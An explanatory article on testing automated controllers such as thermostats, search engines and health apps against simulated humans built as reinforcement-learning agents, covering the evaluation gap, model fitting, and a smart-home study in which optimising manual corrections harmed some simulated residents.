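# Modelling humans as reinforcement-learning agents to test automated controllers

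## How a controller is tested on a simulated human

An automated controller acts on a person's surroundings, or on what the person sees, without waiting for an instruction each time. Examples include thermostats, assistive robots, recommender systems and chat assistants. Before real people use a controller, its developers often test it on a simulated human, a computer program that stands in for the person and reacts to what the controller does. The program's rules and numbers, called the human model, determine what the simulated human wants, how it chooses and how it learns.

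Many human models come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This seems to suit people, who also tend to repeat what has worked for them. But testing a controller on a simulated human measures how well it works with the model, which may differ from the people who will later live with the controller.

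### The test loop

Take a thermostat that adjusts itself. One test run goes like this:

1. The environment, here a simulated room, presents a state: the temperature, the humidity and what the occupant is doing.
2. The controller reads the state and raises the heating, lowers it or leaves it alone.
3. The simulated human acts as well, either by overriding the setting or by carrying on with the evening.
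4. The environment works out the next state from both actions.
5. The program records a metric, such as the number of manual corrections so far, and goes back to step 1.

The run stops after a fixed number of steps. The developers average the metric over many runs and compare the average with a threshold to decide whether the controller passes. The same loop can test systems besides heating. For a search engine, the state is the page of results plus everything the user has done so far, and the simulated human clicks, rewrites the query or gives up. For a chat assistant, the simulated human is now usually a language model that writes messages.

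Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, give several reasons for testing on simulated humans instead of real people. Recruiting people costs money. People also change as they use a system, so a volunteer who tries two controllers is slightly different by the second, and nobody can rerun the experiment exactly. A live trial on customers avoids recruitment but may expose them to a bad system. Developers can reset a simulated human to the same starting point as often as they like, and it can replace people whose data are confidential, such as patients in a test of medical-record search.

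Testing in a home also takes a long time. *SimuHome* (2025), a simulator for language-model agents that run household devices, speeds up the clock because waiting in real time for scheduled operations would make large tests infeasible. Researchers often test a controller in simulation before testing it with people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), for example, compared controllers on a generic simulated building, trained one on a digital copy of a real building, and then ran it in an occupied dwelling.

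### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent is in a state and takes an action. The environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number that may be negative. The reward function gives that number for each action in each state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward.

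Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, ten points that arrive ten steps from now are worth about 3.5 points today, compared with about 0.01 with γ = 0.5. In a human model, γ represents how patient the person is, so a modeller who picks a value for it is making an assumption about that person's patience.

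The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could simply take the highest one in every state. It starts without them and has to estimate. The classic method is Q-learning, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) credits to Watkins and Dayan (1992). After each step it corrects one estimate:

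Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the value the step turned out to have minus the value the agent had expected.

Suppose a simulated occupant sits in a cold room, and its current estimate for turning up the dial is 2. It turns up the dial and loses a point for getting off the sofa, so r = −1. The room is now warm, and the best action in a warm room has a Q-value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the step is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the prediction error is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. With α = 0.2, the estimate rises by 0.3, to 2.3. If the same thing happens again and the other numbers stay the same, the estimate rises to 2.54, and with enough repetitions it settles at 3.5. A learner that always took the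 action with the highest estimate might never discover that another one was better, so developers usually make it act at random some of the time and reduce the randomness during training.

In many tests, the controller is also a reinforcement-learning agent with its own reward function. *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (Suman, Etemad and Rivest, 2021) simulates a smart home that loses one point whenever the resident changes the temperature or humidity. The resident's rewards come from comfort and daily activities, so the home can improve its score in ways that don't benefit the resident.

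### Why people came to be modelled as reward learners

In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) trace the idea behind reinforcement learning to Edward Thorndike, who watched cats escape from puzzle boxes and concluded that actions with pleasant outcomes become more likely. Leon Kamin later found that rats learned nothing about a new cue when an old cue already fully predicted the outcome, which suggested that learning requires surprise. Psychologists put this into equations, and in the 1980s Sutton and Barto extended the equations into temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

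In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported on macaque neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Most of those they recorded (55 to 80 per cent) fired more after an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and at their usual rate when a reward was fully expected. The bracketed term in the Q-learning update is likewise positive after a good surprise, negative after a disappointment and zero when things go as predicted. Suman and colleagues cite this discovery when explaining why reinforcement learning became a standard way to model people.

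The recordings have replicated well, but researchers disagree about what they mean. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found a circuit in mice that appears to compute just this kind of error. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice that heard a tone and got sugar water about once a minute needed some 94 pairings to learn the link, while mice with ten minutes between pairings needed about nine. Both groups therefore learned in roughly the same total time. The standard account does not predict this, because a fixed α per experience would have given both groups about the same number of pairings. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework a good deal or to drop it.

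This research makes the general form of a simulated occupant's learning rule plausible, but it doesn't measure how much a particular person minds a cold room or a walk to the dial. The modeller has to get those numbers from another source.

### Partner in training, partner in testing, judge

A human model can do three jobs, and it helps to keep them apart because developers often give all of them to one model.

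A simulated human can be used to train a controller or to test one. A controller that learns by trial and error may need thousands of episodes, far more than volunteers would sit through, so it learns from the simulated human's reactions instead. In testing, the controller's policy is already fixed, and the simulated human is used only to measure how well that policy works. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, name training and testing as the critical roles of user simulation.

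Finally, the test needs a judge, a rule that scores how good the outcome was for the person. Balog and Zhai give an example from the training of chat assistants. People compare answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the reward model then scores new answers in their place. They describe the reward model as essentially a user simulator, though one whose workings are hard to interpret.

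Even a simple metric can contain a model of a human. Rank-biased precision, a score for search engines that Balog and Zhai discuss in their 2024 book, assumes a user who reads the first result and then moves on to each next one with a fixed probability p. A relevant page at rank i adds (1 − p) × pⁱ⁻¹ to the score. If one engine returns a relevant page only at rank 1 and another returns relevant pages only at ranks 2, 3 and 4, the first scores higher when p = 0.5, by 0.50 to 0.44. If the user is assumed to be more patient, with p = 0.9, the second scores higher for the same results, by 0.24 to 0.10.

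If the same human model is used to train, test and judge a controller, the test cannot reveal mistakes in that model. For example, if the simulated human is always asleep by ten but some real people stay up later, the controller learns to cut the heating at ten. The simulated human sleeps through the test, and the evaluation shows no problem. Testing with a different model can reveal such a mistake. In the smart-home simulation, one resident's mean reward rose from 253 without the smart home to 260 with it, but the mean reward of another resident, who had different preferences and a different reward function, fell from 264 to 197.

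### The evaluation gap

J(c, h) is the expected score of controller c with human h, which is the average over every way a run could go, weighted by probability. Balog and Zhai's book describes a general version, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. In that framework, each possible interaction has a reward and a cost for the user. Rewards and costs are summed separately over all interactions, weighted by how likely the simulated user is to produce each one. Combining the two sums into a single J still requires someone to decide how much comfort makes up for one trip to the dial.

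Now let ĥ be the human model and h the real person. The evaluation gap is the score with the model minus the score with the person:

gap = J(c, ĥ) − J(c, h)

A positive gap means the simulation makes the controller look better than it is. Suppose a thermostat's score is 10 minus the average number of manual corrections per day, and the pass mark is 7. In the human model, the occupant goes to bed at ten and likes a cool bedroom. The real occupant works at the kitchen table until midnight. Thermostat A turns the heating down at ten, and thermostat B turns it down at midnight.

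| | Score with the model | Score with the person | Gap | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat A | 8 | 5 | +3 | False pass |
| Thermostat B | 6 | 9 | −3 | False fail |

Thermostat A passes because the simulated occupant corrects it only twice a day, while the real occupant corrects it five times. This is a false pass, in which the test accepts a controller that would fail or do harm with real people. Thermostat B is a false fail, in which the test rejects a controller that would have served the person well. A false fail wastes a good design, but a false pass puts a bad controller in somebody's home.

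A positive gap produces a false pass only if it is larger than the margin by which the controller cleared the threshold. Thermostat A cleared the threshold by 1 point and had a gap of 3, so its pass was false. With a gap of 0.5, it would have scored 7.5 with the person and deserved its pass. A developer can guard against false passes by requiring a wide margin, but needs some idea of how large the gap might be, which the simulation alone cannot provide.

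More simulated runs do not help either. If the daily number of corrections has a standard deviation of 2, a hundred simulated days are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.2, and ten thousand days to within about 0.02. The extra runs make thermostat A's 8 more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the 5 that the person gives it.

The metric can also miss the harm altogether. If the person at the kitchen table gives up on the dial and puts on a coat, corrections drop to zero, and thermostat A scores a perfect 10 with a real person who is cold every night. The pass is still false, even though the gap is now negative.

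Developers who only want to know which of two controllers is better can tolerate a larger gap. If the model adds 3 points to both scores, their ranking stays the same. The ranking is wrong only when the two gaps differ by enough to outweigh the real difference between the controllers, as they do for A and B. Balog and Zhai argue that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful, because comparing systems requires less accuracy than measuring how well each one really performs.

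Researchers have tested search engines on both simulated and real users for decades, with mixed results. The traditional laboratory test uses a fixed set of documents, queries and relevance judgments, and Balog and Zhai treat it as a crude simulation of a user. They report that it has been reasonably reliable for comparing retrieval systems. Simulated and real users also gave consistent results in a later study of an interface that adapted itself to the screen. But around 2000, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues found that systems that had done better in the laboratory test brought no improvement when real people used them. Smith and Kantor found the opposite error in 2008, when people given a deliberately degraded search engine changed how they searched and did just as well as with the standard one.

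## Building a human model from reinforcement learning

To model a human as a reinforcement-learning agent, a builder has to decide what the simulated human observes, what actions it can take, what it is rewarded for, how steeply it discounts later rewards, how it learns, and what physical and mental limits it has. A few of these choices come from data about people, and the builder makes the rest by hand.

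### Where the parts come from

For the occupant of a heated room, the choices might look like this:

| Part | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Room temperature, time of day | By hand |
| Actions | Turn the dial, open a window, carry on | By hand |
| Reward function | Points for comfort, minus points for getting up | Form by hand; weights by hand or, for a few of them, from data |
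| Discount factor | How much a warm room in an hour counts now | By hand in engineering, often from data in psychology |
| Learning algorithm | Q-learning or a relative of it | By hand |
| Limits | Misreading the dial, forgetting, tiredness | Earlier laboratory studies or by hand, sometimes from data |

Fitting a model to data means searching for the parameter values that make a person's recorded behaviour most probable. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) set out the procedure in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*. At each recorded moment, the model assigns a probability to the person's next action, given everything that had happened up to then. The builder adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and keeps the parameter values with the highest sum. Suppose an occupant turned up the dial on two cold evenings. If the model assumes that getting up is a small nuisance, it assigns the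 two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the sum is −0.33. If it assumes a large nuisance, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 and the sum is −1.71, so the small nuisance fits better.

Fitting adjusts only the parameters of a model whose form, including its list of actions, somebody has already chosen. If putting on a coat isn't on that list, the simulated occupant will never do it, whatever the discount factor. Some researchers have tried to automate the choice of form as well. In *auto-psych* (2026), language-model agents propose two or three models of how people think, write them as programs, fit them to participants' data and propose new ones after each experiment.

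### A model of when people switch tasks

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning as a Model of Human Task Interleaving* (Gebhardt, Oulasvirta and Hilliges, 2020) models people who divide their time between several tasks, such as writing a paper and browsing the web. The model is meant to predict when a person leaves a task and what they turn to next. It is one of the more carefully tested human models of this kind, and Suman and colleagues later based the residents of their smart home on it.

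Each task is a sequence of states that represent progress through it. In a reading task, for example, the state is roughly the position of the scroll bar. Each state s has a reward r(s) for continuing the task and a cost c(s) for interrupting it. The cost is high in the middle of a paragraph, where it is hard to resume reading, and low at the end of one.

The agent makes its decisions on two levels. The lower level decides whether to continue the current task or leave it, with these rewards:

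R(s, continue) = r(s)

R(s, leave) = −c(s)

When the lower level leaves a task, the upper level picks the task with the highest expected reward, after subtracting a penalty for recalling the state of that task. The lower level stores its values by type of task, so an agent that has learned about reading in general can estimate the value of a text it has never seen.

To decide whether to leave, the agent needs to compare the current task with everything else it could be doing. Gebhardt and colleagues therefore split the value of an action into three parts, a method they took from Andre and Russell (2002):

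Q(s, a) = immediate reward + completion + outside options

Completion is the discounted reward still to come from the current task after this step. The outside options are the discounted value of whatever the agent does after leaving the task. Without the outside options, an agent would judge its writing only by the rewards of writing and would never leave for a more attractive alternative.

Suppose a writer earns nothing for the next three steps and 10 points for the fourth, which finishes the paper. Leaving the paper now carries a 1-point penalty, and the other tasks are together worth 6 points to someone who starts them immediately. For simplicity, this value of 6 is the same for both discount factors.

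| Discount factor | Action | Immediate | Completion | Outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Continue | 0 | 7.29 | 3.94 | 11.23 |
| 0.9 | Leave | −1 | 0 | 5.40 | 4.40 |
| 0.5 | Continue | 0 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | Leave | −1 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Gebhardt and colleagues use the discount factor, γ, to represent executive control, the ability to resist a small reward now for the sake of a larger one later. For example, a writer who finishes a paper with γ = 0.9 leaves to browse with γ = 0.5. In their simulations, an agent with γ = 0 switched to browsing at once, one with a high γ wrote without interruption, and one with an intermediate γ waited until the end of a chapter, where the penalty for leaving was small. People also tend to switch at such boundaries.

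### How well it predicted 211 people

The researchers then tested the model on 211 people (after exclusions), nearly all recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site. Participants had six tasks open in a browser and too little time to finish them all. There were four types of task: reading avalanche bulletins, copying sentences, doing sums and picking out pictures of aeroplanes. Participants earned points that converted into money, and the researchers told them how each task paid.

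The researchers drew up the states and costs of each task by hand and took the rewards from the points. From each person's behaviour they fitted only a discount factor, a general cost of switching and, for each of the four task types, a number that scaled its cost. They couldn't easily write down the probability of each action, because the agent has to be retrained for every set of values. Instead they used approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates behaviour with trial values, compares it with the person's and uses the difference to choose better values. Fitting one participant took about 104 minutes on a desktop computer. *Differentiable User Models* (2022) addresses this bottleneck by replacing slow cognitive models with fast approximations that can be fitted with much less computation.

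The researchers held out each participant's last trial from the fitting and used it to test the model. They compared the model with random choice and with a myopic baseline, which always picks the task whose next step is best after accounting for switching costs. The myopic baseline was strong because it used the true rewards and costs of that next step, whereas the model used learned estimates.

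| What was predicted | Hierarchical model | Myopic baseline | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which task came next | 51% | 41% | 22% |
| Leaving a task | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Continuing a task | 86% | 73% | 50% |

Looking ahead helps to explain what people did, although the model still predicted the wrong next task about half the time. It also did no better than the myopic baseline at predicting the overall order in which people visited the tasks. Participants continued at 95 per cent of the decision points, so a rule that always predicted "continue" would be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every switch. The researchers therefore scored leaving and continuing separately.

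The fitted values carried some information about individuals. The model reproduced 67 per cent of a participant's actions in the held-out trial with fitted values, compared with 54 per cent with random ones. But when the researchers fitted the same participant twice, the two runs often disagreed. The values that scale the cost of each task type can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and they differed between runs by 0.32 to 0.38 on average, about as much as two numbers drawn at random from that range (0.33). The discount factor was more consistent, with an average difference of 0.20. Gebhardt and colleagues explain that a participant could score well either by being patient or by finding switches costly, and the data did not distinguish between the two.

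The simulated participants also scored higher than the real ones, averaging 36.7 points against 33.2. The journal version, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Explains Task Interleaving Behavior* (2020), found a similar problem in the reward function. Reading gave the highest reward but was the least popular task, perhaps because it was hard, and the reward function had no term for difficulty. This happened even in a laboratory game whose designers had set the rewards, and someone modelling a household would not have known reward values to start from.

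The agent learns on both levels during the same training, which may also differ from how people learn. Chen, Held and Braem (2025) point to earlier studies suggesting that people learn on different levels of abstraction one after another.

### People as optimal within their limits

Gebhardt and colleagues trained each agent for 250 rounds, enough for its reward to stop rising, before comparing it with people. Used this way, reinforcement learning computes a good policy, and the agent need not learn that policy the way a person would.

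Many human models use reinforcement learning in this way, under the name of computational rationality. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) defines a computationally rational policy as one that maximises an agent's utility given its bounds and its goals. The modeller specifies the person's goals and limits, such as slow eye movements or a poor memory, and reinforcement learning finds the best behaviour possible under those conditions. Behaviour that looks irrational can be a sensible response to a limit. For example, someone may look at the same menu item twice because they have forgotten it.

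The limits often come from older experiments. For example, the 2016 model of people searching drop-down menus uses an eye-movement time measured in a separate laboratory study. This is a strength because the builder cannot adjust the number later to correct a bad prediction.

Developers already use these models to train controllers. *MARLUI* (2022) pairs a simulated user with an interface that learns to adapt to it, and models the user's decisions separately from the movements that carry them out. In *Supporting Task Switching with Reinforcement Learning*, Lingler, Talypova and colleagues trained a system that automatically switches people between tasks. It learned its schedule from a user model with human constraints such as limited vision.

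The difficulty with this approach is that any policy is optimal under some cost function, as Ostwald and colleagues point out. If a simulated occupant stays seated in the cold, the modeller can add a dislike of standing up just large enough to make sitting the best choice. The model then fits the behaviour but does not explain it, and its predictions may fail when a controller lets the occupant change the temperature by voice. The claim that people are optimal within their limits is informative only if the modeller has evidence for their limits and goals besides the behaviour these are meant to explain.

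### Simulated bodies

Some human models include muscles. *MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) provides designers with a simulated arm with 26 muscles that learns to point at targets and press buttons. A designer could use it to compare layouts for a public display before building one. The arm receives its own joint angles, speeds and muscle activity as input, along with the target's location, so it doesn't need vision. Random noise in the muscle signals makes its movements imprecise, like a human's. Researchers still disagree about the right form of this noise, so the designer can change it.

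The reward function has four terms: a penalty for distance from the targets, a bonus for each target reached, a bonus for finishing, and a penalty for effort based on the square of the muscle signals. The designer sets the weights with sliders. The arm saves energy when the effort weight is high and moves faster when it is low, so an estimate of how tiring a layout is depends partly on the weights the designer chose.

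Training on the standard pointing task took 36 minutes, compared with 6.9 hours for an earlier simulator on the same hardware. The researchers used Fitts's law to check that the movements were plausible. Under this law, pointing time increases linearly with a standard index of difficulty, which is higher for smaller or more distant targets. The simulated arm's movement times fit this line well (R² = 0.89), and its speed rose and fell in the bell shape typical of human reaching.

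This is evidence that the arm moves in a generally human way, but R² measures only how close the points lie to a line. An arm that took twice as long over every movement would have the same R². The check also does not involve any particular person's arm. Bhattarai and colleagues mention that another group found the earlier simulator generalised poorly, because even changing the arm's length required tuning the settings by hand and retraining.

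### Learned test drivers

Racing teams have professional drivers test new car settings in a simulator, which takes a lot of the drivers' time. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) at the Toyota Research Institute trained an agent to stand in for these drivers. The human model here tests a car rather than a controller, but the logic is the same. A real driver also took the same test.

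The agent observes the car's motion, its settings and the edges of the track over about the next five seconds of driving. It earns reward for every metre of progress and loses reward for leaving the track, wearing out the tyres, or moving the wheel or pedals faster than human drivers do. The researchers chose these observations and rewards by hand, along with a discount factor of 0.99. They gave the agent and one professional driver four versions of the same simulated car, including an understeering version with less grip in the front tyres and an oversteering version with less grip in the rear tyres.

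| Car | Driver's best lap (s) | Agent's best lap (s) | Agent faster by (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.38 | 96.63 | 1.75 |
| Understeer | 99.06 | 97.46 | 1.60 |
| Oversteer | 99.13 | 96.90 | 2.23 |
| More grip | 96.82 | 95.76 | 1.06 |

Both the driver and the agent were fastest in the car with more grip and second fastest in the baseline. The driver was 0.07 seconds slower in the oversteering car than in the understeering one, which is close to a tie, while the agent was 0.56 seconds faster in it. An oversteering car is unstable, and the agent could catch it with quick corrections. An engineer who relied on the agent would therefore expect losing rear grip to add 0.27 seconds a lap, when it added 0.75 for this driver.

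The researchers also tried to make the agent drive more like the human. In one version, they trained it to choose the same steering and pedal inputs as the driver in situations taken from his recorded laps. It learned to do this very well, but its path around the track was no closer to his. Small differences add up over a lap, and the agent soon reaches positions that the recordings don't cover. In another version, they changed the reward function to penalize straying from the driver's average path. The measure of path deviation then fell from about 86,000 to about 500, and the agent became slightly faster.

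In *An Adaptive Human Driver Model for Realistic Race Car Simulations*, Löckel, Ju and colleagues (2022) at Porsche started from imitation instead of reward, training a neural network on laps by professional drivers. This preserves each driver's style but does not teach the network to adapt when the track changes, so they interviewed a race engineer about how drivers adapt and built the answers into the model. The model predicts a racing line for a new track from experience on other tracks, then corrects its mistakes lap by lap. A driver model trained on reward adapts without such additions, though it may adapt better than any person could.

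### Small models for health apps

An app that encourages physiotherapy exercises has perhaps a few dozen interactions with a person before they give up on it, whereas a racing simulator can supply millions of practice steps. The app therefore needs a human model with few parameters to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a model, called a chainworld.

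The states form a chain leading to the goal, such as a healed shoulder, plus one state for having quit. At each step the person either exercises or doesn't. Exercising takes effort and may bring the person one state closer to the goal. Skipping risks losing progress or dropping out. Reaching the goal brings a reward, but quitting also brings one, because it is a relief. The person knows all this and plans perfectly, but may discount the future so steeply that the goal hardly counts.

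If every session brings one step of progress, the value of keeping going with k sessions left is

V = γᵏ × goal reward − effort × (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each session gives a reward of −1, and quitting, for simplicity, gives 0. A patient with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 finds the exercises worthwhile only when two or fewer sessions remain. With γ = 0.9, the same patient would find them worthwhile with six or fewer remaining. Now suppose the app can raise γ from 0.5 to 0.9 for one session, perhaps by asking the patient to imagine the healed shoulder vividly. This prompt changes the patient's decision only when three to six sessions remain. With more than six left, the patient would quit even with the prompt, and with two or fewer, the patient would exercise without it.

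Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best controller for any chainworld divides the chain into three stretches: one where no intervention works, one where the controller intervenes, and one where it leaves the person alone. Any of the three may be empty, and if prompts are heavily penalized, the controller waits until the person is nearer the goal. The controller policy that scores highest with a given human model is called the best response to that model.

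They then define two human models as "AI equivalent" if both have the same best response once the states and actions of one are matched to those of the other. The models can have different rewards, and the simulated people can behave differently. Any human model whose best response has the three-part shape is equivalent to some chainworld. This covers people whose motivation grows as the goal gets closer, people whose progress has many dimensions that can be reduced to one distance, and people who may quit abruptly for one of several reasons.

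This result is very useful to a developer looking for the best controller, because a crude human model can lead to the same controller as a more detailed one. But the result covers only the best controller, and a test has to judge whatever controller it is given. For example, prompts make some people less patient or make the exercises more of a burden. The researchers prove that such a person is equivalent to one on whom prompts have no effect, since in both cases the best controller sends no prompts. A badly designed app that prompts all day would look merely wasteful when tested on the unaffected person, but it could drive the other person out of treatment.

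Outside the equivalent cases, Nofshin and colleagues relied on simulation. A controller that planned with a chainworld beat five alternatives in 9 of 12 tests where the simulated person departed slightly from its assumptions. It did worst when it misjudged how far people were from their goal, scoring −35.8 when that error was large, against −24.5 for the best alternative. The researchers say psychologists have not verified the model. Their simulated patients also never learn and never tire of the same prompt.

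### Fitting behaviour recorded without a controller

Builders usually fit a human model to recordings of people acting on their own. Gebhardt's participants chose their tasks with no system to nudge them, and the model's success on the held-out trials is good evidence that it can predict those people in that kind of setting. But to test a controller, the simulated human must also react correctly to a controller, which was absent from the recordings.

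Recordings of a person's behaviour may fit two explanations equally well. Nofshin (2024), in *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change*, gives the example of someone who avoids working towards a goal. The person may be short-sighted or may not value the goal much, and observations from a single environment cannot show which.

The writer in the earlier example, who is four steps from earning 10 points and has other tasks worth 6, could be Anna or Ben. Anna is patient, with γ = 0.9 and a leaving cost of 1. Ben is impatient, with γ = 0.5, but he finds it harder to resume his work, so his leaving cost is 2. For him, continuing is worth 1.63 and leaving is worth −2 + 3 = 1. Both keep writing, so recordings of them would look the same.

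A controller now saves everyone's place and notes, so they lose nothing by leaving. For Anna, the value of leaving rises to 5.40, still far below 11.23, and she finishes her paper. For Ben it rises to 3, and he leaves to browse. If the fitted model uses Anna's numbers but the real user is Ben, the controller passes its test and then keeps him from finishing.

A builder can look for this problem in advance with the recovery check that Ostwald and colleagues recommend. The builder invents a person with known numbers, simulates that person's behaviour, fits the model to it and sees whether the fit recovers the same numbers. If fitting Ben's simulated behaviour gives Anna's numbers, the recordings are not informative enough. The check can't detect a part missing from the model, because the invented person lacks it too. To tell the two writers apart, the builder needs recordings in which leaving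 sometimes has little downside.

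## A smart home tested on four simulated residents

Anna and Ben behaved alike until a controller changed their situation. Suman and colleagues (2021) studied a similar problem by simulating four residents in a home that learns to control its own temperature and humidity, and measuring how each resident's behaviour changed. Two residents did at least as well with the automated control as without it, and the other two did much worse.

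### The home and its residents

The residents rest, watch television or exercise, and can interrupt any of these to change the temperature or humidity. To decide whether to stay with an activity, they use the task-interleaving model of Gebhardt and colleagues, with thermal comfort added to the rewards.

The home is a Q-learning agent. It observes the temperature, the humidity and the current activity, and sets the temperature and humidity. Its score depends only on the one-point penalty for manual corrections. This penalty is easy to compute in a real house, where the thermostat registers every correction. But the home cannot measure comfort directly and has to infer it from the corrections.

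The simulation calculates the residents' comfort using the Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), a formula that the Danish engineer Ole Fanger published in 1970. PMV estimates the average rating a large group of people would give a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), where 0 is neutral. Its inputs are air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and the rate at which the body produces heat. A second formula converts PMV into the share of people who would be dissatisfied, which is 5 per cent at a PMV of 0 and about 10 per cent at 0.5.

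PMV therefore describes the average feeling of a group, but the simulation uses it as the feeling of one person. The simulated resident is always satisfied at a PMV of 0, even though one in twenty real people would still be unhappy with the room.

Each resident first trained alone for 350 episodes and learned to manage the settings. The home then joined for another 150 episodes, and the two adapted to each other. The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times.

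### Two reward functions

As in the model of Gebhardt and colleagues, staying with an activity earns r and leaving it costs c. Let d be the size of the PMV, ignoring its sign. Resident A has a comfort band of 0.5. As long as d is within the band, the temperature doesn't affect A's rewards. When d is outside the band, discomfort reduces the reward for staying:

stay = r − d

leave = −c

Resident C has a narrower band of 0.25. Outside it, C also receives relief for leaving an activity:

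stay = r − d

leave = −c + d

Suppose the resident has reached a milestone in a television programme, a point where leaving carries no penalty. The reward for continuing to watch is 0.5, and the room is slightly too warm, with a PMV of 0.4.

| Resident | Comfort band | Relief on leaving | Reward for staying | Reward for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| A with C's narrow band | 0.25 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
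| C | 0.25 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A stays and C leaves. The resident in the middle row is as sensitive to heat as C but stays, because the programme is worth slightly more than the discomfort. Adding relief to A's wide band would not change A's decision either. In this situation, the resident leaves only with both the narrow band and the relief.

These numbers cover only the immediate reward, but a trained resident compares Q-values. With a discount factor of 0.9, C would stay if the future after staying were worth at least 0.33 points more than the future after leaving, since 0.9 × 0.33 offsets the immediate difference of 0.3. A would leave only if the future after leaving were worth at least 0.56 points more.

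Interruption penalties also discourage C from leaving an activity. If only immediate rewards count, C leaves when 2d is greater than r + c. With r = 0.5, C leaves at any PMV above 0.25 if there is no penalty, but only above 0.45 if leaving in the middle of a scene carries a penalty of 0.4. The same warm room can therefore make C leave at a milestone but not a few minutes earlier.

### What happened when the home joined in

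The researchers counted the time steps each resident spent on changing the settings and recorded the resident's mean reward.

| Resident | Steps on settings, without home | Steps on settings, with home | Mean reward, without home | Mean reward, with home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| C | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| D | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |

A developer who tested the home only on A and B would pass it, because both residents spend much less time on the settings and neither loses any reward. B gains almost nothing, but the home would still look harmless.

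Adding C and D to the test would not necessarily change the verdict. The average number of steps on settings across all four residents is 20.5 without the home and 20.25 with it, so a developer who looked only at this average would see a tiny improvement. But A and B together take 15 fewer steps with the home, while C and D together take 14 more. The harm is clearer in the rewards, which fall by about 25 per cent for C and about 21 per cent for D. Averaging rewards across residents would still be questionable, because a point in C's reward function does not measure the same thing as a point in A's.

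C also began to switch between activities often, because relief raises C's Q-value for leaving an activity and discomfort lowers the Q-value for staying. The home probably makes this worse by changing the settings during an activity. A drift to a PMV of 0.4 doesn't affect A's rewards, but it takes C out of its comfort band and may be enough to make C leave the activity.

However, C receives the relief term for leaving an activity, whether or not the room becomes more comfortable. Suppose the PMV stays at 0.4. Two more steps of television give C 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 points. If C leaves and then takes one step of another activity with the same reward, C gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 points in a room that is just as warm. C can collect the relief again at the next milestone. A real person may well leave an activity because the room is stuffy, but they would still be uncomfortable during the next one. Some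 of C's restlessness may therefore come from how the researchers wrote the reward function.

C's mean reward was the highest of the four residents without the smart home and the lowest with it, so C did not benefit from the switching overall. The resident learned to adapt as well as it could to a situation that had become worse.

### Two residents at once

The researchers also put two residents in the same home. Suman reports in a later thesis, *Impact of Reinforcement Learning Enabled Smart Homes on Humans*, that some pairs behaved normally and others showed the same unexpected switching as in the runs with one resident.

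One reason may be that the home's observations include the temperature, the humidity and the activity, but not who is present. If one resident likes to watch television at 20 °C and another at 23 °C, the home can't distinguish the two situations and can only learn one setting for both. A developer who tests each resident separately would miss this problem, because the tests would include none of the six pairs that four residents can form.

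Suman attributes the problem to a lack of personalisation and describes a revised home that estimates which occupant is present, updating a probability for each as it observes the thermal conditions. It identified the occupant correctly 98 per cent of the time with two possible occupants and 67 per cent with five, where guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time. However, these occupants were also simulated, and recognising C would not remove the relief term from C's reward function.

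### Which difference caused the harm

C and D differ from A in both the comfort band and the form of the reward function, so the experiment can't establish that the home harms people with narrow comfort bands. If the narrow band is the cause, developers should worry about people who are sensitive to temperature, but if the cause is the relief term in the reward function, they should first find out whether real people have anything like it.

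C also differs from A in having a higher metabolic rate at rest (1.80) than during a workout (1.15), on a scale where 1 is the rate of a person sitting quietly. One would expect the reverse, and the values may be a mistake. PMV rises with metabolic rate, so in the same room C feels warmer resting than exercising. C therefore needs a cooler room for resting than for exercise, while A needs the opposite.

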